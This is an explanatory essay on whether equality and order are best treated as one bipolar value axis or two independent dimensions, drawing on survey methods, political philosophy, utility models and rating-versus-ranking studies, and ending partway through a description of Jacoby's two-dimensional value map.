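# Equality and order: one trade-off axis or two independent value dimensions

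## What it means for two values to share one axis

People judge governments, laws and policies by goals such as equality and order. They appeal to equality when they defend civil rights laws or redistributive taxes, and to order when they defend policing, national defence or respect for authority. A familiar view of politics places the two goals at opposite ends of a single line, called a bipolar axis. Each citizen has one position on this line, and moving towards one goal means moving away from the other. The rival view treats equality and order as independent dimensions, so a person's position on one does not predict their position on the other.

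Jost, Nosek and Gosling defend a version of the single-axis view in *Ideology*, a review of psychological research on the left and the right. They associate conservatism with preferences for tradition, conformity, order, stability and hierarchy, and liberalism with preferences for progress, rebelliousness, chaos, flexibility and equality. They concede in a note that there are other sensible ways to draw ideological distinctions, but they defend using one dimension because it predicts much else about people. Whether that is a good reason depends on what someone means by putting two values on one axis, and people mean several things by it.

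### Values, equality and order

A value is a general goal or principle, such as equality or social order, that a person uses to judge actions and arrangements. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in life. Because a value applies across situations, it differs from an attitude to one policy. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives an example of a measure that fails to separate the two. Some researchers classify people as "materialist" or "postmaterialist" by the national goals they pick from a list of four. When other researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" on that list with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, because people's answers depended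 on the state of the economy.

Equality has at least two meanings in politics. It can mean equal chances, such as letting every child sit the same examination for a place at a good school, or equal outcomes, such as paying every pensioner the same sum. Equal chances can lead to unequal outcomes, since some children win places through a fair examination and others do not. Textbooks mix the two meanings. Cleveland State University's *Personal Political Values* (2024), a chapter for students of American government, explains that equality does not require the same outcomes for everyone, then lists welfare payments and other redistributive policies among its examples. Survey items are ambiguous in the same way. In one that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey, respondents judge how much they resemble a person who wants equal treatment for everyone in the world and justice even for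 strangers. Respondents who feel a close resemblance may still accept very unequal incomes.

Order is just as ambiguous. It can mean safety under law (low crime, courts that enforce contracts, a state that can defend its territory) or conformity to norms, where people behave as custom and authority expect. Schwartz treats these as two separate types of value. Security covers the safety, harmony and stability of society, and includes the item "social order". Conformity covers restraint of impulses that might upset others or violate expectations, and its items include politeness and obedience. Many people want safe streets without wanting their neighbours to worship or marry as they do. The World Values Survey, conducted in many countries, includes a question about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, which is closer to conformity than to safety.

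"Equality against order" therefore covers at least four different pairings, and a finding about one may not apply to the others. Equal chances and safety under law seem compatible, because honest courts provide some of both. Equal outcomes seem much more likely to conflict with conformity to the norms of an inherited hierarchy.

### What each value opposes

The logical opposites of equality and order are inequality and disorder, but very few people support disorder. Jost and his co-authors gave more than 1,600 visitors to a research website a timed sorting task that measures automatic associations. The average preference for order over chaos was 1.6 standard deviations from neutral, and even strong liberals leaned towards order. The alternative to order in political debate is therefore usually individual autonomy, the freedom to live without direction from the group. *Enforcing Social Conformity*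 (Feldman, 2003) builds a theory of authoritarianism on the conflict between social conformity and personal autonomy.

Equality plays no part in that conflict, and order plays no part in the usual argument over equality, where one side wants a more even distribution and the other tolerates or welcomes an uneven one. *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample* (2023) traces political values to two separate trade-offs along these lines. One is between cooperation and competition, which produces disagreement about inequality, and the other is between social control and autonomy. Introductory teaching often sets both order and equality against freedom. The Cleveland State chapter describes one conflict between freedom and order and another between freedom and equality. Lecture notes from California State University, Long Beach's *Dilemmas of Democracy* call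 the first the original dilemma and the second the modern dilemma. In either scheme, a citizen can consistently be willing to give up some freedom for order and some more for equality.

Placing equality and order at opposite ends of one line is thus an empirical claim. It may be true of a given population, but it cannot be settled from the meanings of the words. *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample* reports that earlier studies found the inequality and social control dimensions to be positively correlated in some places, negatively correlated in others and uncorrelated elsewhere. This variation supports reading the claim as empirical, because a logical opposition would not change from one country to the next.

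### Four groups of citizens

A dimension is a scale on which each person's position is a single number. People's values have one dimension if one number per person preserves what matters in their answers. In *Issues and Dimensions in Public Opinion*, Rovny and Marks describe any such reduction as a simplification that loses information, and they judge by its purpose whether the loss is worth it.

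Researchers usually begin with correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two ratings move together across people. They calculate it by multiplying each person's deviations from the average on the two ratings, averaging these products over everyone, and dividing by the product of the two standard deviations. If the correlation is +1, plotting one rating against the other gives points on a rising straight line, and if it is −1, the line falls. At 0, a straight line does not help predict one rating from the other.

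Suppose 100 citizens give equality and order separate importance ratings from 0 to 10. They fall into four groups of 25, and the average rating for each value is 5.

| Group | Equality | Order | Product of distances from the average | Equality minus order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 8 | 8 | +9 | 0 |
| High on equality only | 8 | 2 | −9 | +6 |
| High on order only | 2 | 8 | −9 | −6 |
| Low on both | 2 | 2 | +9 | 0 |

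The products cancel, so the correlation is zero. The two ratings are also statistically independent, because half of the citizens who rate equality highly rate order highly, and so do half of those who rate equality low.

Suppose an interviewer asks the same 100 people which of the two values matters more. The equality-only group answers "equality" and the order-only group answers "order". The other 50 have no real answer and, if pressed, may as well pick at random, so the town splits roughly in half. A graded scale does not solve the problem. The World Values Survey, for example, uses a 1-to-10 scale for whether international organisations should put being effective or being democratic first, and the instructions tell people with mixed views to "choose the appropriate number in between". On a similar scale for equality and order, citizens who care intensely about both values would mark the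 middle, and so would citizens who care about neither.

A second town has 50 citizens who are high on equality only and 50 who are high on order only, so the correlation between the two values is −1. When asked which value matters more, these citizens also divide about evenly. That result alone can't show whether the two values are independent in the population or perfectly opposed.

The last column of the table is still an axis. A researcher can subtract one rating from the other and rank people by the result, whatever the correlation between the ratings. Adding the two ratings gives another axis, with values of 16, 10, 10 and 4. The sum separates citizens who are high on both values from those who are low on both, but it merges the two groups that the difference separates. Distinguishing all four groups requires both the sum and the difference. So being able to draw a line from equality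 to order is no evidence that the values exclude each other.

Braithwaite (1998), in *The Value Balance Model of Political Evaluations*, divided people into four similar groups by whether they scored high or low on two broader orientations that she described as relatively independent: harmony, which includes equality, peace and care for nature, and security, which includes order and national strength. She called people high on both "dualists" and people low on both "moral relativists". In student samples and a general population sample, dualists and relativists held a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing positions but took part in politics differently. Relativists were warier of overarching principles, spent less time thinking about where they stood between left and right, and were readier to support voting out of self-interest. Braithwaite (2009), in *The value balance model and democratic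 governance*, adds that most people belong to one of these two balanced groups, whose members typically sit in the middle of the left–right scale.

That majority deserves some caution, since the size of each group depends on where a researcher sets the cutoff between high and low on each scale. The difference in political engagement is better evidence for a second dimension, because it would not show up in a single left–right score.

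### Three claims in one line

Putting equality and order on one axis may mean that the goals conflict in the world, so that a society with more of one has to accept less of the other. It may also mean that people who care more about equality tend to care less about order, which is a negative correlation. Or it may mean that one number per person is enough to predict that person's choices. Writers often move between these claims as if one implied the others, but any of them can be true while the other two are false.

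If the four groups live in a city where, for any given budget, each pound spent on police comes out of the fund for schools in poor districts, the two goals conflict as sharply as they could, but the correlation between the citizens' ratings is still zero. One number per person is also not enough to describe these citizens. When the council proposes a new tax to enlarge both funds, citizens who are high on both values have reason to support it and citizens who are low on both have reason to refuse, although equality minus order is 0 for all of them. Schwartz argues that trade-offs among competing values guide action, since almost any act serves some values at the expense of others. That may well be right about the moment of decision, but a citizen who prizes both goals also faces the trade-off, and feels it more than most, so we cannot infer from the existence of trade-offs alone how ratings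 correlate across a population.

People can also divide over goals that do not conflict. In a hypothetical town, better courts would bring both more equality and more order, but one party talks only about equality, the other talks only about order, and supporters adopt their party's emphasis. (Parties do package values like this, and the packages differ between countries.) If residents' ratings of how much they care about each value then correlate at −0.5, a straight-line prediction from one rating accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, which is the square of the correlation. Three quarters of the variation in how much people care about order remains unexplained, so one number per person is far from enough to describe both ratings.

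Two values can share one dimension without opposing each other. Suppose citizens differ only in public spirit, so that each person gives equality and order the same rating, whether 8 or 5. The two ratings then have a correlation of +1, and one number predicts everything that both ratings could. This dimension runs from caring about neither value to caring about both, so evidence that equality and order share one dimension does not by itself show that they are its opposite ends.

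Prediction also depends on which choices a researcher wants to predict. If every decision in the four-group town traded equality against order at the same rate, the difference between the two ratings would predict every decision, even though the ratings are uncorrelated. Jost and colleagues base their case on the predictive success of the left–right line, but the line does not predict all preferences equally well. Among their participants, automatic and stated preferences for order over chaos together accounted for 4.5 per cent of the variation in political orientation, while those for traditional values over feminism accounted for 46 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the near-consensus in favour of order, which leaves little variation for politics to explain. Even so, a person's position on the left–right line is a poor predictor of how much they prefer order to chaos.

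Whether equality and order share one axis or are independent matters in practice to anyone who records what people value. An analyst who places voters on a single line will class as moderates both the people who want equality and order badly and the people who are indifferent to them, and will expect both groups to behave the same way. Survey designers face the same problem. In the 2017 United States data for the World Values Survey's *Freedom and Equality* (2024) item, 1,972 of 2,596 respondents chose freedom as more important and 600 chose equality, and the coded answers include no category for people who value both equally. The problem also arises when AI developers train a reward model, which learns from human choices between two outputs to predict which one people prefer. A choice between an answer that favours equality and one that favours order shows which value prevailed with that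 person on that occasion, but not whether the other mattered almost as much or not at all.

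## Whether a conflict between values makes them one dimension

Order and equality conflict when a city has to take every pound for police out of the fund for poor schools. Several philosophers think a hard choice like this suggests that there really are two goals, and that we have a separate reason to pursue each. Their conclusion is nearly the reverse of the natural picture, in which order and equality are the two ends of a line.

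### Plural values and conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from a lecture at Oxford, argued that people pursue many ultimate ends and cannot achieve them all. He rejected grading all values on one scale because it would reduce a moral decision to a slide-rule calculation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* explains, he thought that values have no common currency and that none takes priority in every case. He still favoured compromise. A society may give up some liberty for equality or security, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* put it, what it gives up remains valuable and the sacrifice is regrettable.

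The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) credits Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams with a well-known argument for plural values based on regret. Someone who takes £10 instead of £5 doesn't regret giving up the £5. If liberty and security were different amounts of one underlying good, a person who chose the larger amount would have nothing to regret either. Thomas Hurka replies that even someone who values only pleasure can have regrets. If they give ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another, they may be sorry that the second person got none. *Value Pluralism* answers that this is no moral loss by that person's own standard, which counts only the total. Regret therefore gives some support to plural values, though a determined believer in a single good can explain much of it away.

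Berlin's most famous example sets liberty against equality. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs." The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that liberty and equality conflict. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he distinguished freedom, the ability to do whatever one likes without interference, from liberty, which covers only the freedom that a government would wrong its citizens by restricting. Under this distinction, a law against murder restricts a would-be murderer's freedom but takes away no liberty. A fair tax takes away no liberty either, because the taxpayer had no right to keep that money.

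Berlin's answer to arguments of this kind was that people who promise that all good things harmonise in a perfect world have changed the meanings of the words, and the values they reconcile are no longer the ones we live by. The disagreement is over whether we can say what liberty is before we know what a fair distribution is. If Dworkin is right, liberty and equality can't be opposite ends of an axis, because a gain in one, properly understood, never reduces the other. But that would not tell us how survey respondents think. Someone who resents a fair tax as an attack on their liberty is using "liberty" in Berlin's sense, and their answers will reflect it.

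Neither Berlin nor Dworkin was writing about equality against order. Berlin lists both equality and public order, along with justice, happiness and security, among the claims that we must weigh against liberty, and he does not say that they oppose each other. One could try to extend Dworkin's approach by defining order as compliance with just institutions, so that an unjust hierarchy would not count as order however peaceful it was. This is fairly plausible if order means safety under law, but much less so if it means conformity to custom, because people can obey customs that are unequal.

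### Weights and priorities

People often represent a conflict between two values by giving each its own axis. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) considers a simple view of justice with two principles, one favouring the greatest total satisfaction and the other favouring its equal distribution. He plots total satisfaction on the horizontal axis and equality on the vertical axis, so each possible arrangement of society is a point. An arrangement above and to the right of another is better on both counts. To compare arrangements that are each better on one count, he uses indifference curves, which join the points that a person judges equally just. The curves slope downwards, and their slope at any point shows how much weight the person gives to each principle there. As equality falls, offsetting a further loss of it takes an increasingly large gain in total satisfaction.

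Two people can accept both principles but have different indifference curves. In Rawls's example, a person who gives equality more weight judges two arrangements equally good, while a person who cares more about total welfare prefers one of them.

If we replace total satisfaction with order, the diagram shows two different things people may mean by a single scale. One is a person's overall score for each arrangement, found by numbering that person's curves from worse to better. The other is an axis from equality to order, where a move in either direction gains one value and loses the other. A person may therefore have a single measure of how good a society is, contrary to Berlin, and still treat equality and order as separate goods that both add to it.

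Rawls objects that a view that leaves the weights to intuition is "half a conception". His alternative is a lexical order, named after dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. A society must fully satisfy the first principle before the second counts. He puts the principle of equal liberty before the principle that governs social and economic inequalities. This ordering works only if the first principle requires something definite that a society can achieve, because otherwise the later principles never apply. Rawls concedes that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general, though it may be a good approximation in special conditions.

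A citizen might put safety first and use equality only to break ties. Rawls notes that no continuous utility function (one without jumps) can represent such an ordering. If both values vary continuously, say from 0 to 1, no numerical score can represent it at all. At every level of safety, full equality would need a higher score than no equality, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of safety could not overlap, because any society with more safety must score above every society with less. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers) that is in no other gap. But there are more levels of safety between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

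When safety and equality are each rated in whole numbers from 0 to 10, a single score, 11 times safety plus equality, can give safety strict priority. One extra point of safety adds 11 to the score, more than any gain in equality can add. So whether a single number can express a strict priority depends partly on how finely someone measures the values.

### Comparison without a common scale

Using either weights or priorities assumes that a person can rank any two societies or call them equally good. Chang (2002) challenges this assumption in *The Possibility of Parity*. She calls it the Trichotomy Thesis, which holds that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good.

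Her first step is the small-improvement argument. She compares a career as a lawyer with a career as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two had been equally good, any improvement to the legal career would have made it the better one. So neither is better and they are not equal. No pair of numbers can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

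Chang uses a tasting example to answer the objection that one career may be better and we just can't tell which. Someone who has tasted a coffee and a tea may judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Ignorance seems unlikely here, because it is hard to see what fact about their own taste they could be missing.

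Chang's second step, the chaining argument, is meant to show that some of the options many philosophers would call incomparable are comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She applies this to each step back up the series and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, describing the two as "on a par".

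Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as someone might "prove" that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes. John Broome suggests that vagueness explains the original examples as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), he compares a fixed musical career with a series of better and worse legal careers and holds that, for a range of the legal careers, it is neither true nor false that they are better than the musical one. The principle behind his argument has attracted many counterexamples, but other philosophers defend the vagueness account because it needs no new relation between values.

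The two accounts have different consequences for a single scale of overall value. If Broome is right, several slightly different sets of weights may be equally acceptable, and a scale can represent any one of them. If Chang is right, exact scores misdescribe the comparison, and replacing them with ranges doesn't help. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity either. Suppose a citizen finds a more equal constitution and a more orderly one on a par. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the one the citizen gives won't show that they rank one constitution above the other.

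People may be able to rank values even if the values have no common unit. The encyclopedia's example is the side and diagonal of a square. Before the discovery of irrational numbers, Greek mathematicians had no unit that measured both exactly, yet anyone could see that the diagonal was longer. So even if Berlin is right that values have no common currency, people may still be able to decide sensibly how much order to give up for equality in a particular case.

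### What choices on a frontier reveal

Even if citizens can rank every outcome and weigh equality against order, a researcher who watches their choices could mistake two dimensions for one.

A frontier is the set of outcomes from which a society can get more of one value only by accepting less of another. If a government has T units of resources, and each can produce either one unit of equality (E) or one unit of order (O), the frontier is the straight line E + O = T. Below the line, some resources are idle and the government could increase both values.

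Let a citizen's satisfaction, or utility, be

a·ln(E) + b·ln(O),

where a and b are positive weights that show how much the citizen cares about each value. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit of equality is worth a great deal where there is little of it and not much where there is plenty. Its exact worth at the margin is a/E, and the worth of an extra unit of order is b/O.

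On the frontier O = T − E. The citizen should move resources towards equality as long as a unit is worth more there, and should stop when the two marginal values are the same:

a/E = b/(T − E).

Multiplying out gives a(T − E) = bE, and therefore

E = aT/(a + b) and O = bT/(a + b).

This point is best because equality's marginal value falls and order's rises as E increases. At this point E/O = a/b, so we can infer the ratio of the two weights from the choice, but not their sizes.

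As an example, the table shows what each of the four equal groups of citizens who were high or low on each value would choose with T = 100. Their ratings of 8 or 2 are the weights. The last column adds a third good, private income, with a weight of 4 for everyone.

| Group | Weights (a, b) | Equality, order | Equality, order, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 8, 8 | 50, 50 | 40, 40, 20 |
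| High on equality only | 8, 2 | 80, 20 | 57, 14, 29 |
| High on order only | 2, 8 | 20, 80 | 14, 57, 29 |
| Low on both | 2, 2 | 50, 50 | 25, 25, 50 |

With two goods, citizens who care a lot about both values make the same choices as citizens who care little about either. Across the town, the weights have a correlation of zero, but the chosen amounts of equality and order have a correlation of −1 because every choice lies on the same downward-sloping line. A researcher who had only these choices would find a perfect bipolar axis, but the constraint on resources would produce that axis whatever the correlation between the weights.

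More choices of the same kind would not help. If order cost twice as much, the citizens would still divide their spending in the ratio of a to b. Rawls's indifference curves have the same limitation. Citizens with weights of 8 and 8 have the same curves as citizens with weights of 2 and 2, because multiplying both weights by four multiplies every utility by four and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Anyone who infers values from choices faces this problem, including developers who train AI systems on human comparisons.

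The third good changes the result. If I is income and c is its weight, the citizen maximises a·ln(E) + b·ln(O) + c·ln(I) subject to E + O + I = T. At the best point a/E = b/O = c/I, so each good's share of the resources equals its share of the total weight. For example, E = aT/(a + b + c). Since E/I = a/c and O/I = b/c, we can now infer from the choice how much the citizen cares about equality and, separately, about order, each relative to income. All four groups make different choices.

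Even with a third good, choices do not reveal the absolute strength of anyone's values. A citizen with weights of 8, 8 and 16 would choose the same as one with weights of 2, 2 and 4. If people differ in how much they care about income, "high on both" can only mean high relative to income. In general, choices among n goods reveal n − 1 ratios, so two goods give one dimension and three give two.

People also divide over a reform that improves both values if they must give up something else for it. Suppose that a reform of the courts would raise equality and order by 10 per cent each, and that the tax to pay for it would cut private income by 25 per cent. A citizen gains (a + b)·ln(1.1) and loses −c·ln(0.75), so with c = 4 the reform is worthwhile if a + b is more than about 12. Only citizens who are high on both values support it. If the tax took 20 per cent of income, the threshold would fall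 to about 9.4 and the two mixed groups would also support the reform, but citizens who are low on both would still oppose it. Votes on such a reform depend on the sum of the weights, which could not be inferred from the choice between equality and order. A free improvement would not divide people in this way, since everyone with positive weights would accept it.

Comparisons between societies can mislead in the other direction. If all citizens had equal weights but some countries had better institutions, and so a larger T, those countries would have both more equality and more order. The two outcomes would have a correlation of +1 across countries, even though each government still faced a strict trade-off at home.

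### How people reason when values clash

How people reason, as well as what they choose, is evidence of what they value. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this reasoning, and his value pluralism model predicts that it depends on how much a person cares about each of two clashing values. Someone who cares far more about one value can easily resolve the conflict by playing down the other. If both values matter a lot to them, and about equally, they can't do this and have to think about how policies affect each value and when to favour one over the other.

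Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, tested an early version on freedom and equality. He used Milton Rokeach's scheme, which puts the two values on separate scales. In this scheme, democratic socialists prize both, laissez-faire capitalists prize freedom, communists prize equality, and fascists prize neither. His data were confidential interviews Robert Putnam conducted with members of Parliament in 1967. Tetlock sampled ten paragraph-length statements from each of 89 members, and coders who did not know the hypotheses scored them from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity. Speakers scored 1 for judging an issue by a single rule, such as the need for the country to tighten its belt. To score 7, they had to recognise competing considerations and explain how they interact, as one did in describing the balance between welfare spending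 and private growth under changing economic conditions.

Moderate socialists reasoned in the most complex way, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest and did not differ significantly from each other. This pattern fits Tetlock's prediction and remained after he controlled for a range of beliefs and attitudes. But he inferred the members' values from their ideology and did not measure them, and his sample did not include a group that cared little about both freedom and equality. The results could therefore reflect only the balance between the two values, which a single axis could capture.

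Tetlock's *A Value Pluralism Model of Ideological Reasoning* (1986) dealt with both problems. Participants ranked a longer list of values by importance, then wrote down their thoughts on policy issues that each brought a different pair of values into conflict. Their reasoning was more complex when the two values were close in rank and when both ranked high, and these effects interacted. Once Tetlock took these effects into account, a participant's place between liberal and conservative added little to the prediction of complexity. Closeness in rank corresponds to the difference between two values, and average rank corresponds to their sum, so a single score for one value minus the other would miss the effect of both ranking high. Like income in the frontier example, the other values on the list make it possible to tell a pair that matters a lot from a pair that hardly matters.

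This is good evidence that people can hold two clashing values on separate scales, though the parliamentary study concerned freedom and equality, and order may behave differently. Later results have been mixed. A test on 126 university students did not support the model. An analysis of US Supreme Court opinions found the most complex reasoning among judges in majority factions, whatever their ideology, and less among judges in minorities or unanimous groups. Judges who write for a majority may have to keep its members in agreement, so complex reasoning can reflect a person's position in a group as well as their values.

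*Revising the value pluralism model of ideological reasoning* (Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner, 1996) added assumptions about the content of a conflict and its social context. Content matters because people refuse to consider some trade-offs at all. Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* gives the example of being asked to put a price on one's children or on loyalty to one's country, which people find morally offensive as well as difficult. Someone who cares deeply about both equality and order might likewise refuse to say how many extra burglaries a fairer tax system would be worth. Their answer would sound as simple as one from someone who cared about only one of those values, so a low complexity score does not show that a value is missing.

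Kellstedt, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) allow that people with several relevant values may reconcile them, as well as feel a conflict or make a trade-off, and propose that political sophistication affects who manages to reconcile them. A voter who believes that fairer courts would also reduce crime has no conflict to resolve, however much they care about equality and order.

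## How ratings and rankings give different answers

The format of a survey's questions determines whether it can detect people who care a great deal about both equality and order. In a rating question, people score each value separately, so they can call both "extremely important". In a ranking question, they rank the values by importance, so one has to come below the other. The two formats have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether values share an axis.

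### The case for each format

The main argument for rankings is that values guide people by being compared with one another. Nearly everyone approves of freedom, equality and social order, so ratings bunch near the top of the scale, and two people who give identical high ratings may still act differently when the values conflict. Jacoby (2014), in *Is There a Culture War*, therefore seeks to measure how a person orders values rather than how they feel about any single one. Rankings also prevent respondents from rushing through a list and marking everything "very important".

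The main argument for ratings is that some people have no order of priorities to report. Someone who values equality and order equally has to invent a difference to complete a ranking. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, defended ratings as the more valid measure. Ratings are also easier to collect, since by one estimate a ranking takes three times as long. In studies that tried both formats on Rokeach's list of values, rankings were slightly more stable over time, but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things about people, so these studies do not settle which format is better.

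### An experiment with parents

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ratings and rankings in an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report version of the study, describes the experiment in detail. The 973 parents in the analysis judged 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience, good manners and curiosity. Some parents, chosen at random, picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. The others rated each quality on a five-point scale.

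The two formats put the qualities in almost the same order on average, with honesty first in both, and the two orders had a correlation of 0.966. But the correlations among the qualities were very different. The rankings gave one factor (an unobserved variable inferred from correlations among answers), with obedience, manners and cleanliness at one end and good sense, responsibility and curiosity at the other. In the ratings, all 13 qualities were positively correlated, so parents who rated obedience higher also tended to rate curiosity higher. The ratings gave two factors, conformity and self-direction, which had a correlation of +0.68.

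Alwin and Krosnick suspected that the positive correlation came from a habit of giving high marks to everything. They split the two rating factors into a weighted sum, which they treated as bias, and a weighted difference, which they treated as the real contrast between self-direction and conformity. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the ranking factor but only 27 per cent in this difference. They took this as a reason to prefer rankings, although the single factor fitted the rankings rather poorly.

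Treating the sum as bias assumes much of what is in dispute. Some parents may really want a child who is both polite and curious, while others care less about both, and the sum would reflect this difference as well as any habit of answering. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, a follow-up to the experiment, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) looked for respondents who had given all 13 qualities the same score. Hino and Imai (2008) report in *Ranking vs. Rating* that about a tenth had done so, and that removing them brought the results of the two formats closer together without making them agree. So careless answering probably explains some of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

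### How a fixed total creates opposition

Rankings have a bias of their own, and we can calculate its size. Suppose each person gives k values the scores x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. In a ranking of seven values, for instance, the top value scores 6, the next 5, and so on down to 0. Everyone's scores add up to 21, so the total has no variance:

Var(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) = 0.

The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If each value has the same variance, s², and the average correlation between pairs is r, then

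k·s² + k(k − 1)·s²·r = 0,

and therefore

r = −1/(k − 1).

When people rank two values, the correlation is −1 because placing one first places the other second. The average correlation is −0.33 with four values, −0.17 with seven and −0.09 with twelve. These correlations don't depend on what the values are or what people think of them. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994) derived the same formula and showed that a fixed total is enough to produce artificial factors with opposed ends. They advised against using factor analysis on such data.

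The formula gives an average, so two values can still correlate positively if other pairs are more strongly opposed. That average is a better baseline than zero. If equality and order had a correlation of −0.1 in a ranking of seven values, they would be less opposed than the average pair.

In the example of the town of 100 citizens, four equal groups rate equality and order at either 8 or 2, with one group for each combination. If everyone also rates five other values at 5 and then ranks all seven, citizens who rate both equality and order high put them in the top two places, and those who rate both low put them in the bottom two. The remaining two groups put the value they rate 8 first and the one they rate 2 last. If citizens break ties at random, the ranks of equality and order have a correlation of about −0.19, although the ratings are uncorrelated.

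The five other values on the longer list do separate citizens who prize both equality and order from those who care about neither, as the third good does on the frontier. The ranking still shows only relative importance, though.

Researchers can introduce the same bias into ratings by centring them, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. This step is common in research on Schwartz's values. It removes a person's general tendency to rate high or low, but it also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so the derivation above applies. If a researcher centres only the two ratings in the town, citizens who gave 8 and 8 and citizens who gave 2 and 2 all get 0 and 0. The mixed groups get +3 and −3, or −3 and +3, and the correlation falls from 0 to −1.

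With more values the loss is less complete, but it can still be severe. Suppose all k ratings have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, say +0.5. Each pair of centred scores then has a correlation of exactly −1/(k − 1), and the result would be the same if the original correlation were 0 or +0.9. Centring removes whatever the ratings have in common, so a researcher with only the centred scores cannot tell whether that was a habit of answering or a real difference in how much people care.

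Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, showed how this can mislead someone who compares individuals. (Psychologists call scores with a fixed total "ipsative.") In his invented data on ten graduate students, one student scores 58 on an examination and another scores 50. After Clemans adjusts each student's four scores to add up to 100, the first student has 23.5 for the examination and the second has 29.2. The order reverses because the first student did even better on other measures. One of the four scores was originally the same for all ten students, and after the adjustment it varies more than any other. In the same way, a value that everyone holds equally strongly could look like the one that divides people most. This is a particular risk for order, which very few people reject.

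### Jacoby's map of seven values

Jacoby's study is the most detailed attempt to find the dimensions of American values from rankings that include both equality and social order. It uses a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults from a 2006 internet survey. Respondents ranked seven values by repeatedly choosing the most important of those remaining: freedom, equality, economic security, morality, individualism, social order and patriotism. Each value came with a short definition. Equality meant that everyone has the same chance to get ahead. Social order meant living without fear in a peaceful society where people respect the law and the authorities enforce it. The study therefore compares equal chances with safety under law, which seem fairly compatible. Morality, defined as living by the rules that most people accept as decent, is closer to order in the sense of conformity.

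The 775 respondents who ranked every value gave 623 different rankings. Freedom was ranked first most often, by 26 per cent, and individualism was ranked last most often, by 34 per cent. Social order came first for 16 per cent and last for 5 per cent, while equality came first for 12 per cent and last for 14 per cent. If first place scores 6 and last place scores 0, social order averages about 3.6 and equality about 3.1, compared with a midpoint of 3.

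Jacoby summarised these orders in a map where each value is a point and each respondent is an arrow starting at the centre. To read a respondent's ranking from the map, we extend the arrow into a line and drop a perpendicular to it from each point. The value whose perpendicular lands furthest in the direction of the arrow ranks highest. In two dimensions, a respondent with an arrow (a₁, a₂) gives a value at the point (p₁, p₂) a predicted score of

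a₁p₁ + a₂p₂.

Jacoby (2014), in *Estimating the Geometric Model of Individual Value Choices*, placed the points and arrows by repeating two steps until the fit stopped improving. The first step uses a standard matrix calculation to find the positions whose predicted scores come closest to the scores in the data. The second adjusts the gaps between each respondent's ranks to suit the map better, without changing their order, because a ranking gives the order of the values but not the distances between them.

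| Dimensions in the map | Share of variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| One | 45.4% |
| Two | 80.4% |
| Three | 87.6% |

Jacoby chose two dimensions because a third adds only about 7 percentage points. Seven ranked values allow at most six dimensions, because the scores have a fixed total and any one can be calculated from the other six. All three percentages somewhat overstate the fit, since the procedure adjusts the data to fit the map. Still, the large increase from one dimension to two is evidence against a single axis, even within rankings.

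The one-dimensional model is a strict test, however, because an arrow on a line can point in only two directions. The model therefore allows only one ranking of the seven values and its exact reverse. Someone who believes in a left–right axis could reply that moderates fall in between and need not share either ranking. The poor fit of one dimension is stronger evidence against a simple opposition between two lists of priorities than against single-axis models in general.

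On the two-dimensional map, equality is right of centre, near freedom and economic security. Social order is at the lower left with patriotism and morality, though a little apart from them, and individualism is alone at the upper left. Respondents' arrows point in every direction, but Jacoby identifies three areas where they are denser.

| Direction of the arrows | Where equality tends to rank | Where social order tends to rank |
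|---|---|---|
| Upper right | In the top three, with freedom and economic security | Just below those three |
| Lower right | In the middle, after morality and economic security | First |
| Lower left | In the bottom three, with freedom and economic security | Near the top, with morality and patriotism |

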